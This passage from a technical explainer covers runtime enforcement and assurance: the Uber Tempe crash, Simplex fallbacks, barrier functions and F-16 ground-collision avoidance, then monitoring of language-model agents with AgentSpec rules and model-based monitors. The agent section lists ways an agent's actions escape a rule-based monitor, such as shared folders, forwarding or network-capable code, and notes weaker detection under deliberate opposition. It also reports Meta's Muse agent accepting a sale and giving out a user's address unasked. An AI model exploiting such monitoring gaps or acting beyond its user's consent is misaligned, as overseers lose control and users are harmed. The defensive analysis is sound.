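The game above moves in steps, but a real drone or car keeps moving between commands. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the permitted behaviour with a hybrid automaton, a state machine in which equations specify how quantities such as speed and distance change within each state. The enforcer can suppress or delay a command, or insert one between two clock ticks.

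They tested it on a simulated cruise control that has to stay more than 10 m behind the car in front. The car starts 95 m behind at 10 m/s, while the car in front drives at a constant 13.9 m/s. A faulty controller sends one command per second and keeps ordering the car to accelerate, which without the enforcer takes it closer than 10 m. The enforcer made four changes:

| Time | Controller's command | What the enforcer did | Reason |
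|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | accelerate | delayed it until 1.29 s | the gap was still below 100 m |
| 5.22 s | none | inserted "keep speed" | the gap was falling below 100 m again |
| 9.0 s | accelerate | suppressed it | the gap was only 79 m |
| 10.67 s | none | inserted "decelerate" | the car was about to break the next limit |

The car stayed more than 10 m behind throughout. The enforcer took an average of 4.67 milliseconds per event, far less than the one second between commands. Its automaton forbids acceleration well before the gap reaches 10 m, so the enforcer is transparent for the automaton's stricter rules but not for the 10 m rule.

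The test covers a single scenario, in which the car in front never brakes. If it did, the enforcer's prediction between two ticks would be too optimistic. The method also requires a hybrid automaton whose reachable states can be computed, which is not possible for hybrid automata in general.

Sarwar and colleagues call a property enforceable if every permitted state allows some action that leads to a permitted state. Taken literally, this condition is too weak, because their automata always allow an action that changes nothing, which satisfies the condition even when a car is about to hit another. An engineer also has to check that some sequence of actions keeps the car in permitted states as time passes, as the algorithm for the fence game does.

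### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 70 km/h with an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data:

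| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected the woman, and the system classified her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification changed repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". The system predicted no collision. |
| 1.5 | The system registered an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it. |
| 1.2 | The system recognised a bicycle in the car's path and could no longer steer around it. It suppressed braking for one second. |
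| 0.2 | The system sounded an alarm and began a plan to slow down gradually. |
| 0.02 | The operator took the steering wheel. |

Whenever the system reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept treating the woman as a new object and never correctly predicted that she would cross the road. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

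Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. In the terms used for enforcers, they accepted a loss of soundness to gain transparency. But the system did not alert the operator when the delay began, and she was looking down towards her phone until about one second before the impact.

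After the delay, the system could decelerate at no more than 7 m/s², and its braking could increase by at most 5 m/s² each second. It was allowed to brake hard only if it could prevent the collision within these limits, and not to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

The NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate of what braking could have achieved 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 m away:

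| Braking from that moment | Estimated result |
|---|---|
| what actually happened | impact at 63 km/h |
| within both of the system's limits | impact at about 56 km/h |
| 7 m/s² at once | impact at just under 30 km/h |
| 9 m/s² at once, the average the police considered possible there | the car stops after about 21 m |

The last two rows omit the time that real brakes need to reach full force, so the car would probably have hit her even with the hardest braking. Removing the one-second delay alone would have made little difference under the system's own limits. To prevent the collision reliably, the system would have had to recognise the danger earlier.

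The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, but Uber deactivated them while Uber's own system was driving. The NTSB found that this removed a layer of protection. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of operators among the contributing factors. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

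Uber later re-enabled the Volvo's functions, let its system keep an object's history when its classification changed, and allowed maximum braking to reduce the severity of a crash. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Nobody can test this claim on the original crash, but the distances make it plausible. The car was about 74 m away 3.9 seconds before the impact, and steady braking at 3 m/s², less than half the system's limit, would have stopped it within 67 m.

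## Switching to a safe fallback in time

The Uber car in Tempe probably detected the danger too late to stop. Runtime assurance is meant to intervene while recovery is still possible. A monitor checks the ordinary controller and, when necessary, corrects a command or hands control to a simpler controller that engineers trust.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* presents the best-known form of this idea, the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

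Switching to a fallback also works for ordinary software. A company that wants to use a fast but unverified sorting program can add a small program that checks every result. If numbers are missing or out of order, a slow but verified program sorts the original list again. The user always receives a correctly sorted list, however many mistakes the fast program makes.

A computer can discard a badly sorted list, but a drone cannot undo a flight across the fence, so its monitor has to switch in advance. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the parts this requires:

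- The main controller does the actual work. It may be a neural network, a complicated program or a human pilot, and the guarantee does not depend on it.
- The fallback controller can do little, but engineers understand it well. On the drone, it brakes as hard as possible and then hovers.
- The monitor compares the drone's state and the main controller's next command with a boundary.
- The switch passes one of the two controllers' commands to the motors.

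### Why the drone stays safe

As in the previous section's game against the wind, only some states inside the fence are safe. The recoverable set contains the states from which one particular controller, the fallback, can keep the drone inside the fence.

Let *R* be the recoverable set. The monitor predicts the drone's next state under the main controller's command. If that state lies in *R*, the switch passes the command on. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over for that step. The proof that the drone never leaves the fence is an induction:

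1. The drone starts in *R*.
2. If it is in *R* at one step and the monitor accepts the main controller's command, the next state is in *R*, because the monitor has just checked this.
3. If the monitor rejects the command, the next state is also in *R*, because the fallback controller keeps the drone in *R* from every state in *R*.
4. The drone is therefore in *R* at every step, and every state in *R* is inside the fence.

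The proof does not depend on how the main controller chooses its commands, so it still holds when the operator replaces the navigation software.

It does depend on several other premises:

| Premise | For the drone | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The run starts in the recoverable set. | It takes off far enough from the fence. | The monitor restarts in mid-flight, close to the fence at full speed. |
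| Every recoverable state satisfies the rule. | The fence on the map is in the right place. | Someone entered a corner of the site wrongly. |
| The fallback keeps the machine in the set. | It can always brake at the assumed rate. | A tailwind or a weak motor reduces the braking. |
| The prediction covers everything that can happen in one step. | It never exceeds its top speed. | A gust pushes it beyond that speed. |
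| Measurements are accurate within a known limit. | Its position error has a maximum. | A metal tank reflects the satellite signals. |
| Checking and switching finish on time. | Both delays have a maximum. | Another program overloads the processor. |
| The fallback's commands reach the motors. | Nothing can block or override them. | The main controller crashes the computer that both controllers share. |

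Engineers often leave such assumptions vague. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance. Safety was the most common guarantee, but it often held only for certain starting conditions, and many papers did not fully specify what they assumed about sensors. Li and colleagues stress that a guarantee proved for a model applies to the real machine only if all its assumptions hold there.

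Hobbs and colleagues do not regard runtime assurance as a substitute for some confidence in the main controller. A bad controller brings the drone to the boundary more often, and each time the drone's safety depends on all the premises being true at once.

### How far from the fence the switch must come

The drone's top speed is 15 m/s and its fallback controller brakes at 3 m/s². The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, switching takes 0.4 seconds, and the measured position can be wrong by up to 3 m. In the worst case, the drone flies straight at the fence at full speed and crosses the boundary just after a check:

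| What uses up the distance | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| flying on until the fallback takes over | 15 × (0.1 + 0.4) | 7.5 m |
| braking to a stop | 15² ÷ (2 × 3) | 37.5 m |
| position error | | 3 m |
| total | | 48 m |

The switch must therefore come when the measured distance to the fence is 48 m.

If a tailwind cuts the braking to 2 m/s², the drone needs 56.25 m to stop instead of 37.5 m. It then crosses the fence at almost 9 m/s and overruns it by up to 18.75 m. Even with the most favourable timing and position error, the overrun is more than 11 m. The monitor detected the boundary and switched on time, as designed, but the engineer's assumption about braking was wrong.

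The engineer could assume braking of 2 m/s² from the start and move the boundary to 66.75 m, or keep the boundary at 48 m and lower the speed limit to 12.4 m/s on windy days. A second monitor could also compare the drone's braking in normal flight with the assumed value and warn the operator when it is weaker. But that check can only detect weak braking after it has occurred, and the strongest gust of the day may arrive during an emergency stop.

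A verified part of the system has to enforce the speed limit. If only the main controller enforces it, the guarantee depends on an unverified program. At 17 m/s, the drone would need almost 60 m to stop and could overrun the fence by nearly 12 m. The engineer also has to allow for wind that pushes the drone beyond the limit.

### A boundary that depends on speed

A fixed boundary 48 m from the fence wastes space. On a square site with 200 m sides, it leaves the drone a central square with 104 m sides, or 27% of the area. With the 66.75 m boundary, only 11% remains. The drone would never photograph most pipes near the edge.

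A slow drone can go much closer to the fence. The next table gives the switching distance for several approach speeds. Because the main controller stays in charge for up to half a second, the distances allow for the drone accelerating towards the fence at 3 m/s² during that time, up to the 15 m/s limit.

| Speed towards the fence | Switching distance if braking is 3 m/s² | Switching distance if braking is 2 m/s² |
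|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 3.8 m | 3.9 m |
| 5 m/s | 12.9 m | 16.4 m |
| 10 m/s | 30.4 m | 41.4 m |
| 15 m/s | 48 m | 66.75 m |

Allowing for weak braking adds almost nothing to the distance the drone must keep from the edge when it hovers, but nearly 19 m at full speed. A drone that approaches the edge slowly can therefore inspect almost the whole site, even under this cautious assumption.

These distances come from a textbook formula for straight-line motion. A real drone moves in three dimensions, has to tilt before it can brake, and may approach a corner where two fences meet, so engineers need more general methods to find the recoverable set.

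### Reachable sets

One method calculates every state the machine could reach under the fallback controller, whatever the disturbance. If the drone is flying at 15 m/s and could brake at anywhere from 2 to 3 m/s², it will stop between 37.5 m and 56.25 m ahead. The current state is recoverable only if this whole range lies inside the fence and the drone can hover safely at every point in it. An engineer can calculate this for all states before the flight, as in the game against the wind, or the monitor can calculate it for the current state during the flight.

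The exact set often has a complicated shape, so programs calculate a simpler, larger set that contains it, such as a box. This is safe, because a larger set can only make the monitor switch earlier. But the excess can accumulate with each calculation. If a square of possible positions turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright square around it has twice the area. After eight such turns, the real square is back where it started, but a program that draws a new upright square each time has one with 256 times the area. This growth, called the wrapping effect, can make the monitor intervene when the drone is in no danger.

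The other difficulty is speed. For a large class of systems, Hobbs and colleagues describe a faster technique that finds a box by simulating a single related system with twice as many variables.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function gives each state a number *h* that is zero or positive in the chosen safe set and negative outside it. For a drone at a distance *d* from the fence, flying towards it at speed *v* and able to brake at 3 m/s², a suitable function is *h* = 6*d* − *v*². It is zero when the stopping distance, *v*²/6, is exactly the distance that remains. (The example ignores delays and position error.)

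At every state in the set, at least one command that the machine can carry out must satisfy the condition

d*h*/d*t* + α(*h*) ≥ 0.

Here d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which *h* changes under the command, and α is a function that is zero at zero and grows with *h*. The condition allows *h* to fall quickly when it is large, more slowly as it approaches zero, and not at all at zero. So *h* never becomes negative, and the machine stays in the set. An older theorem by Nagumo requires only that *h* does not fall on the boundary itself. That is enough for a proof but impractical for a program, because the boundary has no thickness and a drone that checks its position ten times a second would almost never be exactly on it.

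If *a* is the drone's acceleration towards the fence, then *h* changes at the rate −6*v* − 2*va*. With α(*h*) = *h*/2, the condition becomes *a* ≤ −3 + *h*/(4*v*). At 15 m/s, this gives:

| Distance to the fence | *h* | What the condition requires |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 375 | nothing, since the drone cannot accelerate hard enough to break it |
| 60 m | 135 | braking at 0.75 m/s² or more |
| 45 m | 45 | braking at 2.25 m/s² or more |
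| 37.5 m | 0 | full braking at 3 m/s² |

A program called a filter then chooses the permitted command closest to the main controller's command. The drone slows down gradually, whereas Simplex would let it fly at full speed and then make it brake hard. The function α determines how gradually the drone slows. With α(*h*) = 2*h*, the filter would leave the command unchanged at 60 m and intervene later and more abruptly.

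Finding *h* is the difficult part. The distance *d* alone does not work, because its rate of change depends only on the current speed, so whether the condition holds does not depend on the command. The function must also match what the machine can actually do. If it can brake at only 2 m/s², no command satisfies the condition at *h* = 0, and the guarantee fails as it did for the 48 m boundary. Robust versions require the condition to hold for every disturbance within stated limits.

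A related function, the barrier certificate, can also determine when a Simplex monitor should switch. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) uses one to prove that the fallback controller is safe, then automatically derives the switching condition from the certificate. In a detailed simulation of a small power network, the system stayed safe even when the researchers attacked the neural network serving as the main controller.

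### Simulation ahead of time

The third method does not describe the recoverable set at all. At each check, the monitor tests a single state:

1. It calculates where the main controller's command would take the drone in the next step.
2. From there, it simulates the fallback controller until the drone comes to a stop.
3. It accepts the command if the whole simulated path lies inside the fence and ends in a safe hover. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over.

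Simulating one manoeuvre is usually feasible even for a complicated machine, and if the site's owner moves the fence, the engineer only has to change the map. But the prediction can be wrong, because errors grow with the length of the simulated path, the drone might cross a corner of the fence between two simulated points, and a single simulation covers only one possible wind. A monitor that must account for all possible winds has to calculate a reachable set instead.

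Simulation also allows the use of a fallback controller that nobody has proved safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with checks during operation. As Hobbs and colleagues explain, the system always keeps the last plan that passed the check, and follows it if the fallback controller proposes a plan that fails. Mehmood and colleagues used this approach with collision-avoidance neural networks for groups of F-16 aircraft, although the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

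### Which method to choose

| Method | Main work for the engineer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable sets | describing the machine and all disturbances | much computing, and sets that are too large |
| Control barrier function | finding a suitable *h* | hard for complicated machines |
| Simulation ahead of time | writing the fallback and choosing where it ends | depends on accurate prediction |

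Hobbs and colleagues compared switching and filtering on a simple vehicle that kept trying to accelerate into an obstacle. They tested each with a boundary calculated in advance and with one found by simulation. All four versions let the vehicle operate in a similar region, though the filters were slightly more cautious. In the simulated version of Simplex, the switching method, the predicted braking path ran slightly into the obstacle because the monitor detected the danger only after trying one step ahead. Hobbs and colleagues suggest adding a buffer.

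Researchers disagree about which approach causes chatter, the rapid alternation between commands that can wear out motors. Hobbs and colleagues associate chatter with switching and say that filters avoid it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists it among the problems of filters based on control barrier functions. The paper also cites the computing time these filters need at every step, and favors Simplex for machines with little computing power. The amount of chatter probably depends on details such as how often the program runs.

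### The cost of caution and the way back

Every safety margin restricts the main controller. Hobbs and colleagues suggest measuring how long the fallback is in control, how much it changes the commands, whether it intervenes far from any danger, and how large the safe set is. A smaller safe set is easier to prove safe, but it also means the drone takes fewer photographs.

Some newer designs reduce unnecessary interventions by letting the safe and complex sides of the system exchange information. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), Neural Simplex allows limited communication from the safe controller to the complex one. *Synergistic Simplex* extends this cooperation to the programs that interpret sensor data.

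The engineer also has to decide when to return control to the main controller. An unlatched design does this as soon as the danger is over. If a fault makes the main controller fly the drone towards the fence, the fallback brakes, the main controller accelerates again, and this cycle may repeat until the battery runs low. The induction still holds, so P1 is not violated, but the drone takes no photographs.

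A latched design keeps the fallback in control until a separate condition is met. The drone might have to hover for five seconds and move 20 m away from the boundary, or wait for a person to restart the main controller. Waiting for a person is sensible after repeated switches, which suggest a lasting fault, but after a single gust it would end a useful flight unnecessarily.

Hobbs and colleagues also list cases in which runtime assurance is a poor choice. If a simple controller can do the whole job, or if engineers can verify the main controller thoroughly, a monitor and a second controller only add cost, parts that can fail, and ways to attack the system.

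### Machines that cannot stop

A drone can hover as its safe fallback. A fixed-wing aeroplane must keep moving to stay in the air, so its fallback is a path it can repeat, such as a circle. A spacecraft can use a safe orbit.

Circling as a fallback takes more room than stopping. If a small aeroplane flies at 15 m/s and can turn with a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², its circle has a radius of 45 m. If it is flying straight at the fence, it needs 45 m ahead and 90 m to one side. One lap takes about 19 seconds, and a steady wind of 5 m/s moves the circle by about 94 m in that time unless the controller corrects for it. Near the fence, the fallback itself would then violate P1 within a lap.

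Such a fallback also has to tolerate small disturbances. An exact circle or orbit has no width, so the slightest push takes the machine off it. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend a controller that steers the machine back onto the path, or a larger safe region around it.

Even hovering is safe only while the battery lasts, so it cannot provide the indefinite safety that the induction is supposed to guarantee. Either the fallback must be able to land the drone, or the recoverable set must account for battery charge as well as position and speed.

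### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The best-known runtime assurance system in regular use protects fighter pilots from flying into the ground. Such accidents account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths (Weber, 2024, *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*). The pilot has often lost consciousness or no longer knows which way is up. Earlier systems only gave warnings, which are useless to an unconscious pilot (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015, *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*).

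In the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), the main controller is a human pilot. The system repeatedly simulates the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery and compares it with a digital terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, then returns control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain. Before the system entered service, a test team flew it for 141 hours and triggered about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

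In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet (about 5,200 m) as his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. *In the Seat With AGCAS* (Jaros, 2016) quotes an account in which the automatic ground collision avoidance system took over at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. The pilot woke up during the manoeuvre and pulled harder himself. The aircraft levelled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

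Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both publications are undated, so one count may be older. Both organisations helped develop the system, but a save is a fairly clear event because the aircraft records its automatic recoveries. Calculating a success rate would also require knowing how many equipped aircraft hit the ground anyway. The 98% figure often quoted for the system is a design target; according to Lyons and colleagues, its designers meant it to prevent up to 98% of past accidents.

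### Why preventing collisions came third

The designers required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm, to stay out of the pilot's way, and to prevent collisions. It must not act during landing or mid-air refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre, or when a part it relies on has failed. The pilot can also interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. The system guarantees nothing in any of these situations, so the designers gave up some protection to make it acceptable.

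Their reason was that pilots might otherwise switch the system off. One pilot said during development that a single unnecessary recovery would probably be enough, and then the system would save nobody. The designers therefore measured how early a recovery could start without annoying pilots. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds, pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable, and rated the timing. The researchers concluded that a recovery should start no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it would still clear the ground. At the speed of the 2016 dive, the aircraft covers about 500 m in that time.

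Engineers kept adjusting the system after the first tests. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* mentions changes since 2010 to the predicted paths and altitude buffers, meant to widen protection and reduce unnecessary recoveries.

There is little evidence on unnecessary recoveries in service. Jaros quotes a pilot from a test squadron who remembered three in 1,000 flying hours. The pilot also mentioned complaints involving attacks on ground targets, in which pilots dive on purpose and pull up late. This is one person's recollection, and a test squadron may fly differently from others.

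Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms did most to win their trust. The pilots also liked that the system flew the manoeuvre they would have flown themselves, and that two arrows on the display moved closer together as a recovery approached. But Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who trust the system too much may fly more riskily, and that the arrows could help them do so. A margin that engineers chose for one style of flying may then be too small.

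### A standard and a recent flight test

The standards organisation ASTM has a runtime assurance standard for unmanned aircraft, F3269. Hobbs and colleagues report that the first version relied on the Simplex architecture and that the second allowed other kinds of filter. The rationale is that an aircraft can use a main controller that nobody could certify by the usual methods if engineers verify the monitor, the switch and the fallback controller very thoroughly. For the drone's operator, most of the verification work moves from the navigation software to the table of premises. For example, somebody still has to show that the drone can brake at 3 m/s² in the strongest wind in which it will fly.

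The standard also covers aircraft with several fallback functions, which can conflict. If the drone is about to hit a crane near the fence, one function may command it to climb and another to brake, and climbing could take it above 120 m. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular design that responds to the most serious danger first, as a human pilot would, even if the aircraft then leaves its permitted area. A single function that applies all the rules together can find a better manoeuvre, but it costs much more to develop.

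Control barrier functions have also been tested on a fast jet. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports a week of flights with the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 that Lockheed Martin modified for testing autonomous control. The filter, called Guardrails, smoothly blended the pilot's pitch and roll commands with those of a backup controller. It completed all 14 test points, including some in which pilots tried to break the safety limits. These flights are stronger evidence than a simulation because the aircraft, its delays and the air were real. But 14 test points are far too few to estimate how often such a filter would fail in years of service.

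## Monitoring agents built on language models

The filters and fallback controllers on drones and jets depend on equations for how a machine moves. No such equations exist for a software agent built on a language model. The agent is a program that gives the model a task and a list of tools, carries out the action the model chooses, adds the result to the model's input, and asks for the next action until the task is finished. It may send emails, make payments, change files, or write and run programs.

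Suppose the operator of the inspection site uses such an agent to read the drone's photographs and notes, write and submit reports, and email the contractors who do the repairs. Some of the files come from the confidential hall, so the operator adds a rule that the agent must not send a message to an outside address after reading a confidential file.

### Tool calls as events

The agent's trace consists mainly of tool calls, each with a name and arguments. A call to the email tool, for example, contains an address and the message text. This makes monitoring easier in one respect than on the drone, because a program can record an address exactly, while an altimeter always has some error.

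However, whether a call is harmful often depends on what it means in context. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The payment is routine if it goes to the user's son Bob, but if the agent picks a new employee with the same name, the money goes to the wrong person, even though the tool and the amount are the same.

Many actions also cannot be undone. According to Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans*, Meta's agent Muse accepted a $600 offer for a reviewer's keyboard in September 2026 and gave the buyer his pickup address. The reviewer had set a permission to "Always" but thought Muse would still ask him before accepting. He could perhaps have cancelled the sale, but no fallback controller could have undone the disclosure of his address. To prevent such harm, a monitor has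 to check the call before it runs.

### How AgentSpec states a rule

AgentSpec is a small language for such checks. A rule names a trigger, lists conditions, and specifies a response. The trigger can be an action the agent is about to take, a change in its surroundings, or the end of its task. The response takes effect only if every condition is true. The operator's rule could look like this:

```
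rule @protect_confidential_files
trigger send_email
check
  outside_address
  confidential_file_read_earlier
enforce
  stop
end
```

The conditions are ordinary functions that return true or false. They can use the user's instruction and the whole trace so far, so the second one can look for an earlier call that read a confidential file. AgentSpec offers four responses:

- "Stop" ends the task.
- "User inspection" asks a person whether to proceed.
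- "Invoke action" carries out an action the engineer has specified in advance.
- "Self-examination" informs the language model that it has broken a rule and lets it plan another action.

Wang and colleagues built AgentSpec into LangChain, a widely used toolkit for agents, by intercepting the function that carries out each step. AgentSpec checks this rule after the model has chosen to send the email but before the email tool runs.

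The rule is short because the difficult decisions are in its functions. For example, someone has to decide whether *outside_address* is true for a subsidiary's address or an employee's private account.

### What the rule guarantees

In temporal logic, the rule is G(*sendoutside* → ¬O *readconfidential*), where O means "now or at some earlier step". The event that would complete a violation is a call the monitor can refuse, which makes the rule enforceable. The monitor needs to remember only one fact, whether the agent has read a confidential file:

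| Step | Tool call | Confidential file read? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read the price list | no | allow |
| 2 | email a contractor | no | allow |
| 3 | read notes on the confidential hall | yes | allow |
| 4 | email a colleague | yes | allow |
| 5 | email a contractor | yes | stop |

The monitor guarantees that the email tool never sends a message to an outside address after the reading tool has opened a file marked confidential. This holds whatever the language model's goal is and however it words the message. The guarantee requires that every call to these two tools goes through the monitor, that the labels and the address list are correct, that each call runs exactly as the monitor checked it, and that the monitor keeps its memory for as long as the agent keeps its own. If a restart after step 3 erased the monitor's memory but not the agent's, the monitor would allow step 5.

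If the record of a confidential read is lost, the monitor misses a violation, because this rule forbids the earlier event. A lost self-test result causes a false alarm for P5 because P5 requires that result.

### What escapes the rule's vocabulary

The operator wants to keep the contents of the files secret, but the rule mentions only reading and sending. In ordinary work, the agent can do things that fit the rule and defeat its purpose, or the reverse:

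| What the agent does | What the monitor records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| finds a passage from a confidential file through a search tool | a search | miss |
| saves a summary in a folder that contractors can open | a new file | miss |
| emails the summary to a colleague, who forwards it | an internal email | miss |
| runs a program that sends data over the network | a program run | miss |
| tells a contractor that the visit has moved to 3 p.m. | an outside email after a confidential read | false block |

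The engineer can add searches and shared folders to the vocabulary, but a tool that runs arbitrary programs is harder to cover, because one call can contain any number of actions. Cutting the programs off from the network is more reliable, because the email tool is then the only way out. OpenAI applies this principle on a larger scale, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists sandboxes (closed environments that restrict what a program can reach), virtual machines, and barriers that separate the whole computing cluster from the internet during training.

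The false block in the last row occurs because the rule checks the order of calls and ignores the message's contents. Tracking which data flow into which message would help, but AgentSpec's code checks do not do this. One flags any program that both contacts an unapproved website and writes to an output, even if the output is unrelated to the website. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that data-flow analysis could make this check more accurate. Data-flow analysis would still miss a confidential fact that the language model has reworded.

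### How well the rules worked in tests

Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent:

| Agent | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| writes and runs code | RedCode-Exec: 750 risky instructions in 25 categories | the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run |
| controls a robot arm | SafeAgentBench: 250 hazardous tasks in ten categories | the agent completed none of them |
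| drives a car | FixDrive: eight scenarios in which the car broke traffic laws or got stuck | every run complied with the rules |

The AgentSpec paper reports that the system intercepted over 90% of the unsafe code. Its rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs (79%), but in two categories the agent ran code without introducing the fault that the instruction had asked for. Without these categories, the share is 91%. Most of the remaining unflagged programs are in the category of side-channel vulnerabilities (flaws that reveal a secret indirectly), where the rules flagged only three of 25.

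Wang and colleagues examined the 333 flagged programs, judged 58 of them (more than a sixth) harmless, and let those run. The rules flagged these harmless programs even though every instruction in the collection was risky. Because the test used only risky instructions, it cannot measure how often the same rules would interrupt a programmer's normal work.

The robot-arm tests did include safe tasks. The agent completed 58.62% of them without AgentSpec and 54.26% with it, so it lost about one in 13 of the safe tasks it could otherwise do. The rules stopped every hazardous task, including those in a category where the agent had completed 79% without them. One rule covered 96 hazardous cases by allowing the robot to pour liquid only onto listed objects, such as houseplants. This keeps liquid off laptops, but it also stops the robot from watering a flower bed that isn't on the list.

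AgentSpec's rules are based on descriptions of the risks in the same collections used to test them. The evaluation used a tenth of the cases for development and the rest for testing, but both parts contain the same kinds of risk. The results are therefore good evidence that AgentSpec can express rules against known hazards, but much weaker evidence about new ones.

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 language model write the rules. These rules caught 87.26% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. Some were too narrow, protecting only the files named in the examples, and others were too broad, such as one that banned pouring altogether. For the robot arm, Wang and colleagues report 95.56% as both the precision (the share of blocked tasks that were hazardous) and the share of hazardous tasks blocked. They also report a recall of 70.96%, but recall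 normally means the share of hazardous tasks blocked, so it is unclear whether the rules missed about 4% or 29% of them.

Evaluating the conditions takes little time compared with the tasks themselves. It averaged 2.83 milliseconds for the code agent, whose tasks took 25.4 seconds, and 1.11 milliseconds for the robot arm, whose tasks took 9.82 seconds. These figures exclude the time a person takes to answer a question or a language model takes to examine itself.

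### Prediction and verified policies

AgentSpec responds just before a forbidden action, which may be too late for a car about to enter a junction too fast. *ProbGuard* (2025) therefore estimates how likely a violation is several steps ahead. It models an agent's behaviour as a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability for each move between them. Each state is a simplified description of the agent's situation.

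For the site's agent, suppose earlier runs show that after reading a confidential file it starts an email in 30% of cases, and that 20% of these emails go to an outside address. The probability of a violation is then 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% after the file is open and 20% once the agent has started an email. The monitor intervenes when the probability exceeds a threshold:

| Monitor | Runs interrupted out of 100 that read a confidential file | Violations prevented |
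|---|---|---|
| prediction, threshold 5% | 100 | 6 |
| prediction, threshold 10% | 30 | 6 |
| the rule, checked at the email call | 6 | 6 |

The monitor can still refuse the email at the last moment, so predicting a violation earlier isn't worth the false blocks. Prediction is justified when the last step is too late to intervene, as with a moving car or a robot that has already let go of a glass. *ProbGuard* tests its predictive method on embodied agents and autonomous driving, and reports that it can improve safety while preserving task performance. The method estimates probabilities from past behaviour, so an engineer who replaces the language model has to estimate them again.

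Other systems work on the rules themselves. *VeriGuard* (2025) applies verified code generation to agent safety. A proof about a function such as *outside_address* can rule out programming errors, but it will not show that the specification omits private accounts.

*ShieldAgent* (2025) splits a safety policy into rules and basic statements, which it calls predicates. For each action, it plans a series of checks, using similar earlier cases as examples, and runs them with a set of tools to decide which predicates are true. The logic that combines these answers can be exact, but wrong answers can still make the result wrong. If a rule needs three judgements, each right 95% of the time with independent errors, all three are right only about 86% of the time.

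### Language models as monitors

A second language model can read the confidential notes and the outgoing email and assess whether the email reveals anything from the notes. It could allow the message about the 3 p.m. visit and block one that mentions how many tanks the hall contains, even if the agent copied no sentence from the notes. A monitor that checks only tool names and addresses cannot make this distinction.

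In exchange, the operator gives up the kind of guarantee the rule provides. When the rule's monitor reports a violation, the verdict follows from the recorded calls, and anyone can check it. A language model's verdict is an estimate with an error rate, and as with the drone's person detector, there is no formula to check it against. Rewording the monitor's instructions may change its verdict on the same email, and an error rate measured on one collection of emails may not apply to another.

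Another weakness of self-examination in AgentSpec is that the same model chooses an action and judges it, so a misunderstanding that causes a mistake may also keep the model from recognising the mistake. Using a separate model as the judge helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

The error rate also depends on the agent. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability" for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that does not. An operator who installs a new agent therefore has to retest even an unchanged monitor. Language-model monitors have lower detection rates when they are deliberately opposed, so rates measured on accidental errors are too high for such cases.

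### OpenAI's monitoring: most checks come after the action

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published an account of how it monitors its own agents during training, testing and internal use. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers followed by a human response, with the aim of letting people intervene before an incident escalates. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports what each layer does:

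| Layer | What it examines | When it acts |
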